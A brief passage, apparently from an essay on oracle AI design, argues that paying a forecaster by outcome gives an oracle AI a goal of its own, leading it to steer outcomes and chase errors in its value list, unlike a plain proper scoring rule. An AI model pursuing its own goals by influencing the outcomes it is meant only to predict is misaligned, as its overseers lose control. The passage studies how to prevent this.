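In effect, the principal has given the forecaster a share in his business, much as McCarthy conjectured an owner would have to do for a contractor who controlled the outcome. This is an ordinary contract with a human expert, but it defeats the purpose of building an oracle AI, because the system would then have a goal of its own. The system would also pursue any mistake in the list of values, whereas a plain proper score leaves it indifferent between equally predictable outcomes.
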